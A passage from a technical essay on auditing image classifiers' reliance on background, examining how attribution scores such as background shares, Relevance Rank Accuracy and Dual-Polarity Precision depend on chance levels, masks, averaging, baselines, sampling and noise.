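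*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* criticises the practice of making maps non-negative because this can erase the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The paper proposes Dual-Polarity Precision, which treats the two signs separately:

P_pos = positive attribution in T / all positive attribution

P_neg = negative attribution in B / all negative attribution

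Dual-Polarity Precision = (P_pos + P_neg) / 2

The formula uses the absolute values of negative attributions and adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero. P_pos is one minus the positive-only background share. In the example, P_pos is 4/8 and P_neg is 3/3, so the score is 0.75.

Dual-Polarity Precision is high when attribution is positive on the object and negative in the background. This may suit a medical scan in which healthy tissue outside the diseased patch should lower the classifier's output for the disease. But it measures background reliance poorly, because a background that lowers the output also influences the classifier. If the three values of −1 in the example became −10, the absolute background share would rise from 64% to 89%, but Dual-Polarity Precision would stay at 0.75.

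### Chance levels

A background share of 64% is below the chance level in the example image, where the background fills 80% of the area. The chance level is the expected background share when the attributions are shuffled at random over the image. If the target region covers a fraction a of the area, each value lands in the background with probability 1 − a, so the expected background sum is 1 − a times the sum of all values. Shuffling does not change that total, so the expected background share is 1 − a for all three versions, provided the total is not zero.

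In the example, the chance level is 80%, and all three shares are below it. They are as low as these ten values allow, because the object already has the two highest. The absolute share can't fall below 64% however the pixels are arranged.

For the outside–inside ratio, shuffling gives both regions the same average value, so the chance level is close to 1 for images with many pixels. Writing s for the background share, computed from the same values, the ratio over all pixels is

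μ = [s / (1 − s)] × [a / (1 − a)]

With s = 0.5 and a = 0.2, this gives 0.25 as before. It gives 1 when s is at its chance level, 1 − a.

By chance, a fraction a of the top K pixels falls inside the target region, so the expected Relevance Rank Accuracy is a. For Dual-Polarity Precision, the chance levels are a for P_pos and 1 − a for P_neg, so their average is 0.5 whatever the size of the object.

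If a map has no negative values, P_neg is zero and the score is half of P_pos. The shuffling argument gives a baseline of a/2 for such maps, whereas *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* gives 0. In the paper's pet photographs, the masks cover 29.7% of the image on average, so a Grad-CAM map unrelated to the animals would score about 0.15, and comparing Grad-CAM scores with 0 makes them look better than they are.

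| Score | Example | Chance level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed background share | 20% | 1 − a = 80% | Background's part of the net output difference |
| Positive-only background share | 50% | 1 − a = 80% | Background's part of the attribution that raises the output |
| Absolute background share | 64% | 1 − a = 80% | Background's part of all attribution |
| Outside–inside ratio, positive values over all pixels | 0.25 | about 1 | Support per background pixel relative to support per object pixel |
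| Outside–inside ratio, positive pixels only | 0.5 | about 1 | Strength of supporting background pixels relative to supporting object pixels |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.5 or 1 | a = 0.2 | Whether the strongest pixels lie on the object |
| Dual-Polarity Precision | 0.75 | 0.5 | Whether support lies on the object and counter-evidence outside it |

Ignoring the chance level can change a conclusion. Adhikari and Mopuri compared objects that fill 30–50% of the image with objects that fill less than 20%. They found similar background shares and concluded that object size has no marked effect on how a model uses context. However, the chance level for the background share is 50–70% with the larger objects and above 80% with the smaller ones. If the background share is 40% in both cases, an object that fills 40% of the image receives 1.5 times its chance share, and one that fills 10% receives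 6 times. Relative to area, the maps concentrated more strongly on the small objects.

Dividing a region's share of the attribution by its share of the area, as foreground focus does, puts the chance level at 1 for every image. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same correction to track how much relevance a game-playing network gave to the ball, the paddle and other parts of the screen during training. The ratio is more informative for the object than for the background. When the object fills 1.4% of the image, the background's ratio can't exceed 1.014, so even a map that misses the object completely scores close to chance.

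The shuffling argument holds only if a map unrelated to the object is equally likely to highlight any part of the image. But photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre would score above the area-based chance level even though it doesn't depend on the object. Arras and colleagues note that always choosing the centre does well in a related test, which checks whether the map's highest pixel lies on the object. Scoring each map with masks from other images gives a stricter comparison.

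### Where the target region ends

Pascal VOC marks objects with boxes, and a box nearly always includes some background. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed during take-off, whose slim, slanted bodies leave much of the box filled with sky. Attribution on that sky counts towards the object, so the background score is too low if the classifier uses the sky.

Suppose a box in the ten-pixel example also includes two background pixels with attributions of 1 each. The positive-only share drops from 50% to 25%, the absolute share from 64% to 45%, and the signed share from 20% to −20%. The chance level also drops, from 80% to 60%, because the box is larger than the object. Scores from two studies with different kinds of masks therefore aren't directly comparable, even if both studies use the same formula.

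An exact outline can split the attribution for an edge, since networks often respond to edges and an edge has two sides. Kapishnikov and colleagues observed that attributions on either side of a thin edge are often related, and widened their image segments by 5 pixels to include both. On a 224 by 224 image, the same widening would enlarge a square object of 100 by 100 pixels from 20% to 24% of the area. The score can change much more if the attribution is concentrated at the border. The deep network of Bach and colleagues recognised sheep largely by their outline, so a mask that is slightly too tight would count part of this evidence as background.

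Shadows raise a similar problem. In the scenes Arras and colleagues used, all objects stand on the same plain grey surface, so the background should contain no information. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that the shapes cast shadows, so attribution need not stay within the objects' outlines. A network that uses a shadow is responding to the object, even though the spatial definition counts the shadow as background.

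The auditor also has to decide which objects belong to the target region. For the class "horse", any part of a rider outside the horse's mask counts as background. Arras and colleagues found no single correct target region for questions that involve several objects, such as how many things are the same size as a given sphere. They made several masks for each question, ranging from only the objects that the question singles out to every object in the scene. An audit can do the same and report a score for each mask. If the background share falls sharply when the rider is added to the target region, the classifier's apparent reliance on the background is mostly reliance on riders.

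### From three colour channels to one value

Adding a pixel's red, green and blue attributions preserves the total attribution, but taking their absolute values first gives a different map. A pixel with channel attributions of 2, −1 and −1 has a sum of 0, or 4 if absolute values are taken first.

If the zero in the ten-pixel example came from these three values, and no other pixel had channels of opposite sign, taking absolute values before summing the channels would raise the background's sum from 7 to 11 and its absolute share from 64% to 73%. Squaring the pixel values instead of taking their absolute values would lower the share from 64% to 41%, because the object's single value of 3 would count nine times as much as a value of 1.

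Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best result for each attribution method and metric. This was reasonable because they were comparing methods on scenes where they knew which object was relevant. In an audit, picking the combination with the best score would bias the result towards the object, so the auditor has to choose a combination beforehand. The signed sum is the natural choice for Gradient-SHAP because it preserves completeness. The auditor can still take absolute values of the pixel sums afterwards.

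### Logit or probability

The choice between logit and probability can also move the score, because softmax brings in the logits of all other classes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between the gradients. With P for probabilities and S for logits, as before, it is

∂P(c)/∂x_i = P(c) × [∂S(c)/∂x_i − Σ_k P(k) ∂S(k)/∂x_i]

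The bracket contains the gradient of the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Adding the same function t(x) to every logit therefore changes the logit gradients but not the probabilities or their gradients.

Suppose t depends only on the grass and adds 3 to every logit for the ten-pixel image and 0 for the baseline. The background sum for the logit rises from 1 to 4, and the signed background share rises from 20% to 50%. The classifier's probabilities for each image stay exactly the same. Ordinary training compares only probabilities with labels, so it does not determine t. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two training runs could produce networks that behave alike but have very different logit maps. Their argument shows that this can happen, but not how often.

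For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar relation between whole maps, before the removal of negative values:

map of P(c) = P(c) × Σ P(k) × [map of S(c) − map of S(k)], summed over all other classes k

If a meadow raises the logits for "cow" and "sheep" equally, it doesn't change the probability of one relative to the other, but the logit map for "cow" would still highlight it. A background score based on the logit therefore includes support that the background gives to many classes at once, while a score based on the probability mainly reflects what separates the class from the most probable alternatives.

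Probabilities can also cause problems, because the gradient of P(c) is close to zero when P(c) is close to 1, and a Grad-CAM map can then fade away. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that follow a path from a baseline, which would include Gradient-SHAP. An auditor can also explain the difference between two logits, such as "cow" minus "sheep". This cancels the common function t and keeps the attributions in logits, but the result depends on which rival class the auditor picks.

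Yang and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks they had trained to respond to a planted pattern. Switching between signed and absolute values changed how well the maps located the pattern, and so did switching between logit and probability.

### True or predicted class

The true and predicted classes are the same for a correctly classified image, but for a misclassified one the auditor has to choose which class to map. Suppose a network labels a cow on a beach "seashore". The map for "seashore" may lie mostly on the sand and water, which would give a high background share and point to the cause of the error. The map for "cow" shows which pixels supported the correct label, and these may be mostly on the animal. The same mistake can therefore raise or lower the model's average score, depending on which class the auditor chooses.

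Arras and colleagues explained the predicted answer, and Adhikari and Mopuri explained the top predicted class. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead averaged their ratio over all images that contain the class, whether or not the classifier recognised it. Explaining the predicted class suits an audit of the model's actual decisions, but the map does not always show the cause of an error. In an example from Adhikari and Mopuri, a network's predictions for a picture of a sofa included labels such as "lakeside", which reflected the surroundings. The Grad-CAM map for the top prediction still highlighted the sofa, so a background score would have missed the scene's influence.

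## Averaging the score over a dataset

A background share describes one image. To score the whole model, the auditor has to decide how much weight to give each image, and this decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### The mean of the shares and the share of the sums

Suppose an audit covers two images and uses absolute attributions. In the first image, the object's attributions add up to 9 and the background's to 1, so the background share is 10%. In the second, they add up to 0.2 and 0.8, so the share is 80%. The mean of the two shares is 45%. If the auditor instead adds up the attributions of both images before dividing, the background share is 1.8 out of 11, or 16%.

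Let s_i be the background share of image i, t_i its total attribution and N the number of images:

mean share = (1/N) Σ s_i

pooled share = Σ t_i s_i / Σ t_i

The pooled share weights each image by its total attribution. It differs from the mean share by a term that contains the covariance of t and s, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

pooled share = mean share + Cov(t, s) / mean(t)

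In the example, the covariance is −1.575 and the mean total is 5.5, which accounts for the drop from 45% to 16%.

Pooling lets images with large total absolute attribution dominate the score. By completeness, the absolute attributions of an image add up to at least the gap between its logit and the baseline's, so an image with a very high logit has a large total. An image that the classifier barely recognises may count for little, even though the background could well determine the prediction. A map full of positive and negative noise also has a large absolute total, so it gets extra weight. The mean share avoids both effects, but it counts an image with almost no attribution as much as any other. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari et al.) uses the mean share because total attribution varies between images.

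The chance level must use the same weights as the score. If the background fills 50% of the first image and 90% of the second, the chance level is 70% for the mean share and (10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9) / 11, or 54%, for the pooled share.

Ratios are harder to average than shares. If two images have outside–inside ratios of 4 and 1/4, the classifier's preferences are equal and opposite, but the mean ratio is 2.125, which looks like a strong preference for the background. The mean of the inside–outside ratios is also 2.125, which looks like a strong preference for the object. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1, which indicates no preference either way. Foreground focus, the object's share of importance divided by its share of the area, has a related problem. It can reach 50 for an object that fills 2% of the image but only 2 for an object that fills half of it, so a few small objects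 can dominate the mean.

### Signed shares with totals near zero

When signed shares are averaged, one image whose total is close to zero can dominate the mean. Suppose that in 99 of 100 images the object adds 4 logits and the background adds 1, so each has a signed background share of 20%. In the last image the object adds 4 logits and the background removes 3.9. The total is 0.1 and the share is −3,900%, which lowers the mean over all 100 images to −19%. If the background removes 4.1 logits instead, the total is −0.1 and the share is 4,100%. This change of 0.2 logits in one image raises the mean by 80 percentage points, to 61%.

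Adding more images does not solve this problem. If the totals vary continuously around zero, a larger dataset will contain totals even closer to zero, and the mean may not converge. The median is 20% in both versions of the example. The pooled signed share is 19% in both, because the last image adds almost nothing to the overall total.

An auditor can also average the regional sums and skip the division. Completeness carries over to these averages:

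mean A_T + mean A_B = mean f(x) − mean f(x′)

In the first version of the example, the object adds 4 logits on average and the background adds 0.95. However, signed sums can cancel between images. If the background adds 2 logits in half of the images and removes 2 in the other half, its mean contribution is zero, even though it shifts the logit every time. Averaging |A_B| instead gives 2, the size of the shift in each image.

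### Averages by class, object size and correctness

A single mean also depends on how many images of each class the dataset contains. If 900 dog pictures have a mean background share of 20% and 100 boat pictures have 70%, the mean over images is 25% and the mean over the two classes is 45%. An auditor who reports only the first figure would miss the high background share for boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an older classifier relied on water to recognize boats.

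*Natural Adversarial Objects* is an early example of averaging by class, though it studied a detector rather than a classifier. Its dataset contains 7,934 photographs on which the detector EfficientDet-D7 made confident mistakes, such as classifying a shark as an aeroplane. The researchers ran EfficientDet-D4, a smaller model from the same family, on 1,000 randomly chosen images and computed Integrated Gradients for the class output of the highest-scoring box. They then divided the attribution inside the predicted box by the total. If an image contained two people, they computed attributions for each separately, so the second did not count as background for the first.

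For most classes, most of the attribution lay inside the box. This result is hard to interpret without the size of the boxes, which determines how much attribution would fall inside them by chance. The paper does not give this size or explain how it treated negative values. It supports its conclusion with a second test, which kept the most confidently detected object and replaced everything else with one of six scenes, such as a forest or a beach. The object's probability changed little on average. But this test used another detector, Mask R-CNN, so the two results may not describe the same model.

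The auditor can compare averages for small and large objects only after adjusting each for its own chance level, for example by subtracting each group's mean background area from its mean background share. Classes also often differ in object size, so a class can have a high background share just because its objects are small.

Adhikari and colleagues also compared images that the classifier got right with those it got wrong. They used 3,602 photographs from the nine-class dataset of Xiao and colleagues and 10,149 from their own dataset, ImageNet-CS, which adds fog, snow, blur and other disturbances only to the background. They kept only images in which the background fills more than 30% of the image. For a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the background share was about 20% higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones on the first dataset, and about 10% higher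 on the second. They interpret this as a sign that the background contributes to errors. The difference could also arise because images with small or unclear objects are both harder to classify and more likely to have high background shares.

Splitting by correctness makes it harder to compare models, because they misclassify different images. Suppose model A is right on 90% of the images, with a mean background share of 30% on those and 50% on the rest. Model B is right on 70%, with shares of 29% and 49%. Model B has the lower share in both groups, but its overall mean is 35% and A's is 32%. Comparing the models only on images that both classify correctly removes this effect, but it leaves out the errors that may matter most in an audit.

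The largest difference Adhikari and colleagues report is between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the nine classes. They computed the maps with Score-CAM, a method like Grad-CAM that weights each channel by the class score of a masked image instead of by gradients. The background share was below 40% for the first network and above 60% for the second, on both the original photographs and those with new backgrounds. Accuracy on the original photographs was almost equal, at 95.9% and 95.8%. When the backgrounds changed, accuracy fell more for the network with the higher background share, by an average of 14.9 points compared with 10.0 for the other.

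Other results from Adhikari and colleagues make the absolute background share look less meaningful. The background still received more than 30% of the attribution when they replaced it with black, noise or a mean value. Among correctly classified images, the share barely changed between original and swapped backgrounds. A large part of a 30% share may therefore be attribution that the method gives to any background, regardless of its content. They left out SHAP because they considered it poor at producing smooth maps for images, so their figures do not carry over to Gradient-SHAP.

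### What a confidence interval over images covers

Studies often report the mean score with a standard deviation or a confidence interval. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies from image to image and does not shrink as the dataset grows. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images.

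Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, measured where Gradient-SHAP places its positive attribution on the brain scans of 47 test patients. On average, 0.882 of it fell inside the tumour, with a standard deviation of 0.100, while the tumour filled 0.109 of the image. The positive-only background share was therefore 12%, compared with a chance level of 89%. The standard error is 0.100 / √47, or 0.015, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean fraction inside the tumour runs from about 0.85 to 0.91.

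This interval shows how much the result might change with other patients and the same trained network. It does not include the variation from training the network again. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs with the same data and design produce different networks. Hsu and Yu trained their network once and note that their intervals cover only variation between patients, not between random starts or splits of the data.

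A simple model separates the two sources of variation. Let σ_m be the standard deviation of the mean score between retrained networks and σ_e the standard deviation between images. For J networks, each scored on its own n images, the standard error of the overall mean is

SE = √(σ_m² / J + σ_e² / (J × n))

Suppose σ_m is 2 percentage points and σ_e is 20. With one network and 200 images, the images contribute 1.4 points to the uncertainty. With 20,000 images they contribute 0.14, but the 2 points from retraining remain. An auditor who trains three networks, scores 200 images with each and treats the results as 600 independent measurements gets a standard error of 0.8 points instead of the correct 1.4. In practice, the auditor would also have to estimate σ_m from only three networks.

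An interval over images is the right one for auditing a single finished network, because that network won't be retrained. Showing that one architecture or training method relies less on the background than another requires several trained networks of each kind, and the ResNet-50 comparison above has only one of each.

There is good evidence that retraining changes individual maps. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared two independently trained networks of the same design and found that their maps differed considerably for every method it tested. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that networks trained with different random seeds, data orders or dropout rates learn different features. It attributes the differences in explanations to the networks rather than the explanation methods. Dataset averages can be steadier than single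 maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* found that its dataset-level rank correlations were largely stable across seeds.

Even when the mean is stable, two models with the same mean could favour the object in quite different images. Comparing their scores image by image would reveal this. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) reports the mean positive attribution on the interior, edge and background of 100 painted fragments for three versions of a classifier, and also checks whether the versions agree fragment by fragment. The share of attribution on the fragment had a correlation of 0.74 between the baseline and a version that masks the background. A version that fills in the background had lower correlations with these two, at 0.47 and 0.50.

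### Gradient-SHAP scores for eleven models

Cedro and Chlebus, in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, report Gradient-SHAP scores for enough models and datasets to show typical averages. They tested whether larger networks have maps that match the masks better. Their 11 models range from 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters. They trained seven convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned two convolutional networks and two vision transformers that had been pretrained on other images.

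Cedro and Chlebus trained each model on a two-class task on each of three datasets: COVID-QU-Ex (chest X-rays with infected areas outlined), the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs, and a set of chest X-rays with pneumothorax (collapsed lung) outlined. All images were greyscale and 224 by 224 pixels. They used three random seeds for each model and dataset, which made 99 runs in all. For each run they drew 200 test images and computed maps with five methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Gradient-SHAP, Grad-CAM, and feature permutation, which swaps 16 by 16 pixel patches between images and measures the effect on performance.

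The table gives the range of Gradient-SHAP results over the 11 models, with each model's results averaged over its three runs. The chance level for Relevance Rank Accuracy is the average mask area. AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Mean mask area | Relevance Rank Accuracy | Dual-Polarity Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
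| COVID-QU-Ex | 18.1% | 0.198–0.233 | 0.495–0.502 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 29.7% | 0.325–0.356 | 0.499–0.503 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.016–0.031 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.77–0.87 |

On the pet photographs, the best model has a rank accuracy of 0.356, so 36% of its highest-ranked pixels lie on the animal, where chance would give 30%. The margin is similar for the infected areas in the COVID-19 X-rays. For pneumothorax, the highest score is about twice the chance level, but 97% of the top pixels are still outside the mask. Dual-Polarity Precision stays within 0.005 of its chance level of 0.5.

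Model size made no consistent difference. Across all methods and both scores, 42 of 90 comparisons between models of different sizes were statistically significant, and the largest model ranked first in only 11 of those. Pretraining had a significant effect in 30 of 60 comparisons, half in each direction. For Gradient-SHAP, the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had the highest rank accuracy on the pet dataset and the lowest on both X-ray datasets, although its AUC was the highest or tied for highest on all three.

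The significance tests treat the 600 images per model as the sample, so they do not properly account for the scores coming from only three trained networks. They also detect differences too small to matter in practice. On COVID-QU-Ex, the four ResNets trained from scratch have Dual-Polarity Precision between 0.497 and 0.502. These differences are statistically significant, but every value is practically at chance. Cedro and Chlebus describe most effects as negligible to small and call three seeds a minimal estimate of the variation between runs. The scores varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.02 for Gradient-SHAP. This is limited evidence of reliability, because maps of pure noise would also average close to chance for every seed.

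### Two readings of a score near chance

These scores may mean that the networks do not use the marked region. Cedro and Chlebus lean towards this explanation for pneumothorax, where AUC is reasonable but hardly any of the top pixels lie in the mask. They say this is consistent with networks that rely on confounds or imaging artefacts, though they add that useful clinical signs can lie outside the outline. Alternatively, the networks may use the region but the map contains too little spatial information to show it.

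A short calculation shows that the average score cannot separate the two. Suppose a network relies only on the animal, and a fraction q of the top pixels reflects this while noise scatters the rest evenly over the image. The expected rank accuracy is

q + (1 − q) × a

where a is the animal's share of the area. With a = 0.297, a score of 0.356 requires a q of only 0.08. A network that looks at nothing but the animal, explained by a map that is 92% noise, would therefore get the same score as a network that uses the whole picture almost evenly and has a perfect map.

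Dual-Polarity Precision is even less informative here. It is 0.5 for any map whose positive and negative values have the same spatial distribution, including one with evenly scattered attributions. If 80% of the positive and 80% of the negative attribution lies on the object, the score is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. Gradient-SHAP maps often mix the two signs at neighbouring pixels, so the score could stay near 0.5 wherever the attribution lies. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately would avoid this.

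On the pet photographs, the evidence supports the second reading. Ten of the 11 models reach an AUC of at least 0.98, which would be very hard to do from the background alone. The exception is a network pretrained on chest X-rays, which did not converge and reached only 0.85. Its Gradient-SHAP rank accuracy is 0.329, slightly higher than the 0.325 of the largest vision transformer, whose AUC rounds to 1.00. Since the score is almost the same for a poor classifier and a nearly perfect one, it probably reflects the attribution map more than the model.

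Different attribution methods also give different results for the same network. For the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, rank accuracy on the pets is 0.458 with Grad-CAM and 0.356 with Gradient-SHAP. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that Grad-CAM's smooth maps may have an advantage with large objects. But *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) found a similar contrast among pixel-level methods. In its sample of ImageNet photographs, expected gradients spread attribution into the background, while the paper's own method kept most of it within the object.

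The results for pneumothorax are less conclusive. All five methods score close to chance, which is consistent with a network that does not use the collapsed lung. However, the average mask covers only 709 pixels, less than the area of three of the patches used in feature permutation. Grad-CAM on a ResNet usually starts from a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covers 1,024 pixels of the image. Feature permutation and Grad-CAM would have trouble locating such a small region even if the network relied on it entirely, so their low scores add little evidence to that from the gradient methods.

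Cedro and Chlebus also tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained parameters in ten randomly chosen layers with new initial values and compared the maps before and after. For Gradient-SHAP, the average correlation dropped to between 0.004 and 0.23, depending on the model. The maps therefore depend on the trained network, but a map can change completely when the network changes and still look like noise.

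Gradient-SHAP can score well above chance, as Hsu and Yu's 0.882 shows. But their network, CSFINet, performs segmentation, assigning every pixel to one of three kinds of tumour tissue or to the background. A pixel's label naturally depends on that pixel and its neighbours, so the attribution for a tumour region should lie mostly in and around the tumour. A classifier's single output for the whole image is not tied to a location in this way. The area-based reference may also be too low. If it counts the empty space around the head, and the brain fills 40% of the image, a map spread evenly over the brain alone would put 0.27 of its attribution inside the tumour.

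The same caution applies to the small margins above chance in the classifier results. *READ* (2026), a study of video attribution, included a control map that always highlights the centre, and it achieved substantial localisation scores because the marked objects tend to be near the centre. Image structure can also raise scores. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, on a classifier of crop diseases. After the researchers randomised the final classification layer and the last feature block, the maps still correlated at 0.81 with the originals. The paper warns that SmoothGrad's high rate of hits on diseased patches may partly reflect edges and textures in the photographs. Either centred objects or image structure could raise rank accuracy a few points above the mask area, even if the classifier made no particular use of the object.

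## How baselines, sampling and the choice of method change the score

Even with the model and photograph fixed, the auditor must choose a baseline, the number of random draws, the amount of added noise and the attribution method. Any of these choices can change the background share by tens of percentage points.

### One image, three baselines

Suppose a classifier's output is the brightness of the object plus the brightness of the background, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

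f = object + background

In the photograph, the object has a brightness of 0.9 and the background 0.2. The gradient is 1 for both regions everywhere, so each region's attribution is its brightness minus the baseline's.

| Baseline | Object | Background | Signed share | Positive-only share | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | −0.3 | −300% | 0% | 43% |
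| White (1) | −0.1 | −0.8 | 89% | undefined | 89% |

All three rows satisfy completeness, so the attributions in each row sum to the photograph's output minus the baseline's. The output is 1.1 for the photograph and 0, 1 or 2 for the baselines. With the black baseline, the attributions sum to 1.1, of which the background contributes 0.2. With the grey baseline, they sum to only 0.1, because the bright object adds 0.4 and the dark background subtracts 0.3.

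The baseline can also reverse a comparison between images. A second photograph with the same object and a background of 0.6 has an absolute share of 40% with the black baseline and 20% with the grey one. An auditor who ranks images by background share would rank the second photograph as more suspicious than the first with the black baseline, but less suspicious with the grey one.

Real networks are similarly sensitive to the baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed maps for 500 ImageNet photographs and scored them by inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The baseline also changed which method came first. Their method, which fades in coarse structure before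 fine detail, did so with the zero and blurred baselines, and Guided Integrated Gradients did with the average colour.

### Dark pixels and random baselines

A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, as Kapishnikov and colleagues show with a photograph of a black beetle. Integrated Gradients left the centre of the beetle blank and highlighted bright pixels in the background. A background score would count the highlighted pixels as background reliance whether or not the network used them.

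Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) that any single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour. A random-noise baseline matches some pixels by chance, which leaves random gaps in the map. Averaging over many noise images, or many training photographs, fills these gaps.

Kapishnikov and colleagues object that maps from random baselines change with every run and can contain spurious patterns. They use one black and one white baseline instead, since a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1. However, the two attributions can have opposite signs. In the brightness example, a mid-grey pixel gets 0.5 from the black baseline and −0.5 from the white one, so its combined attribution is 0.

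Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline causes a different bias. A pixel's attribution then depends on how much the pixel differs from its surroundings, so smooth areas receive little attribution. A photograph of a bird against a clear sky would tend to have a low background share even if the network relied on the colour of the sky.

Sturmfels and colleagues also compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in the logit. Noise and training images did well overall, and the blurred baseline matched them when the test removed pixels by blurring. The result therefore depends partly on whether the test and the baseline represent missing pixels in the same way, and Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

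### The baseline set is part of the question

When the baselines are photographs, the attributions account for the difference between the output for this image and the average output for those photographs. In the brightness example, the background share would be 0% if every baseline had a background of 0.2 and a black object area, and 100% if every baseline had a black background and an object area of 0.9.

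If an image shows a cow on a pasture and the baselines are other pasture photographs, the grass may get little attribution even though the cow logit depends on it, because the baselines contain grass too. Using beach photographs as baselines would reveal the grass's contribution. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut therefore needs baselines that don't contain the background feature involved.

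For a pathology slide with a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) draws baselines from slides without one. The paper argues that baselines from the same class make attribution maps less discriminating, and that a dataset-average baseline favours the most common class.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the baseline set as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates. They explained the same predictions of the same models five times, each time with a new draw of 100 baselines. For one neural network that predicts credit problems, the most important feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between runs, and the top three features differed in 49%. With 1,600 baselines, the top three differed in 19%.

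When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random baselines with 100 typical cases found by clustering, repeated runs became much more alike, but the explanations could move further from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with the clustered baselines, against 6% with random ones. Stable scores therefore do not show that the baseline set suits the question. These percentages do not apply to Gradient-SHAP on images, because the study used Kernel SHAP and a related method on tabular data, and some of the variation came from other random steps.

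*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background. An audit that tests whether the classifier uses the background cannot assume that the background is irrelevant.

### Sampling error

Even with a fixed baseline set, Gradient-SHAP only estimates the attributions from random draws. For example, the earlier function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With an input of 2 and a single baseline of 0, a random point on the path is equally likely to fall on the rising or the flat half, so each draw is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The correct attribution is 1, and the standard deviation of a draw is also 1, so the average of K draws has a standard error of 1/√K.

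The standard error is 0.45 with Captum's default of five draws and 0.07 with SHAP's default of 200. With five draws, the average can only be 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 or 2, so it is never exactly right, and it is off by at least 0.6 in 37.5% of runs.

These errors average out in a signed sum but not in an absolute sum, because there an error in either direction adds to the total. Suppose an image has 20 object pixels that behave like the example, with draws of 2 or 0, and 80 background pixels with draws of +1 or −1. Every background pixel has a true attribution of 0, so the true background share is 0%. The table gives the background share calculated from the expected absolute sums.

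| Draws | Standard error per pixel | Absolute background share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 18% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3% |

With one draw, the background's share of the attribution equals the chance level of 80%. Averaging over more images does not help, because sampling error inflates the share in every image. The auditor has to increase the number of draws until the share stops changing.

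The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. It is a weaker check because positive and negative errors can cancel in the sum. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to satisfy completeness, and they used 500 samples.

### What added noise does

Both libraries can add random noise to the image before each draw. For a linear classifier, the noise makes the draws more variable but leaves the average attribution unchanged. For other classifiers, it can also change the average.

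Suppose the output is the sum of the squared pixel values and the baseline is black. Without noise, a pixel of value x gets an attribution of x². With noise of standard deviation σ, it gets x² + σ² on average. If 20 object pixels have a value of 0.5 and 80 background pixels are black, the background share is 0% without noise. It rises to 13% with σ = 0.1 and to 36% with σ = 0.2, because the noise makes the background pixels nonzero.

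Noise makes maps smoother because gradients in deep networks can differ sharply between nearly identical images, and averaging over noisy copies evens out these differences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a trade-off in which more noise makes the explanation more stable but moves it further from the actual image. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest another reason for the smoothing. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can get the information it needs from one of them, but adding independent noise to each pixel makes it less informative about its neighbours.

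Noise can therefore lower an absolute background share by reducing fluctuations, or raise it as in the example. The direction depends on the network.

### Shifting the input without changing the predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that two networks with identical predictions can get different maps. Their first network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second had the same weights but took values from −1 to 0. To compensate for the shift m, they changed the constants in the first layer:

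b₂ = b₁ − w·m

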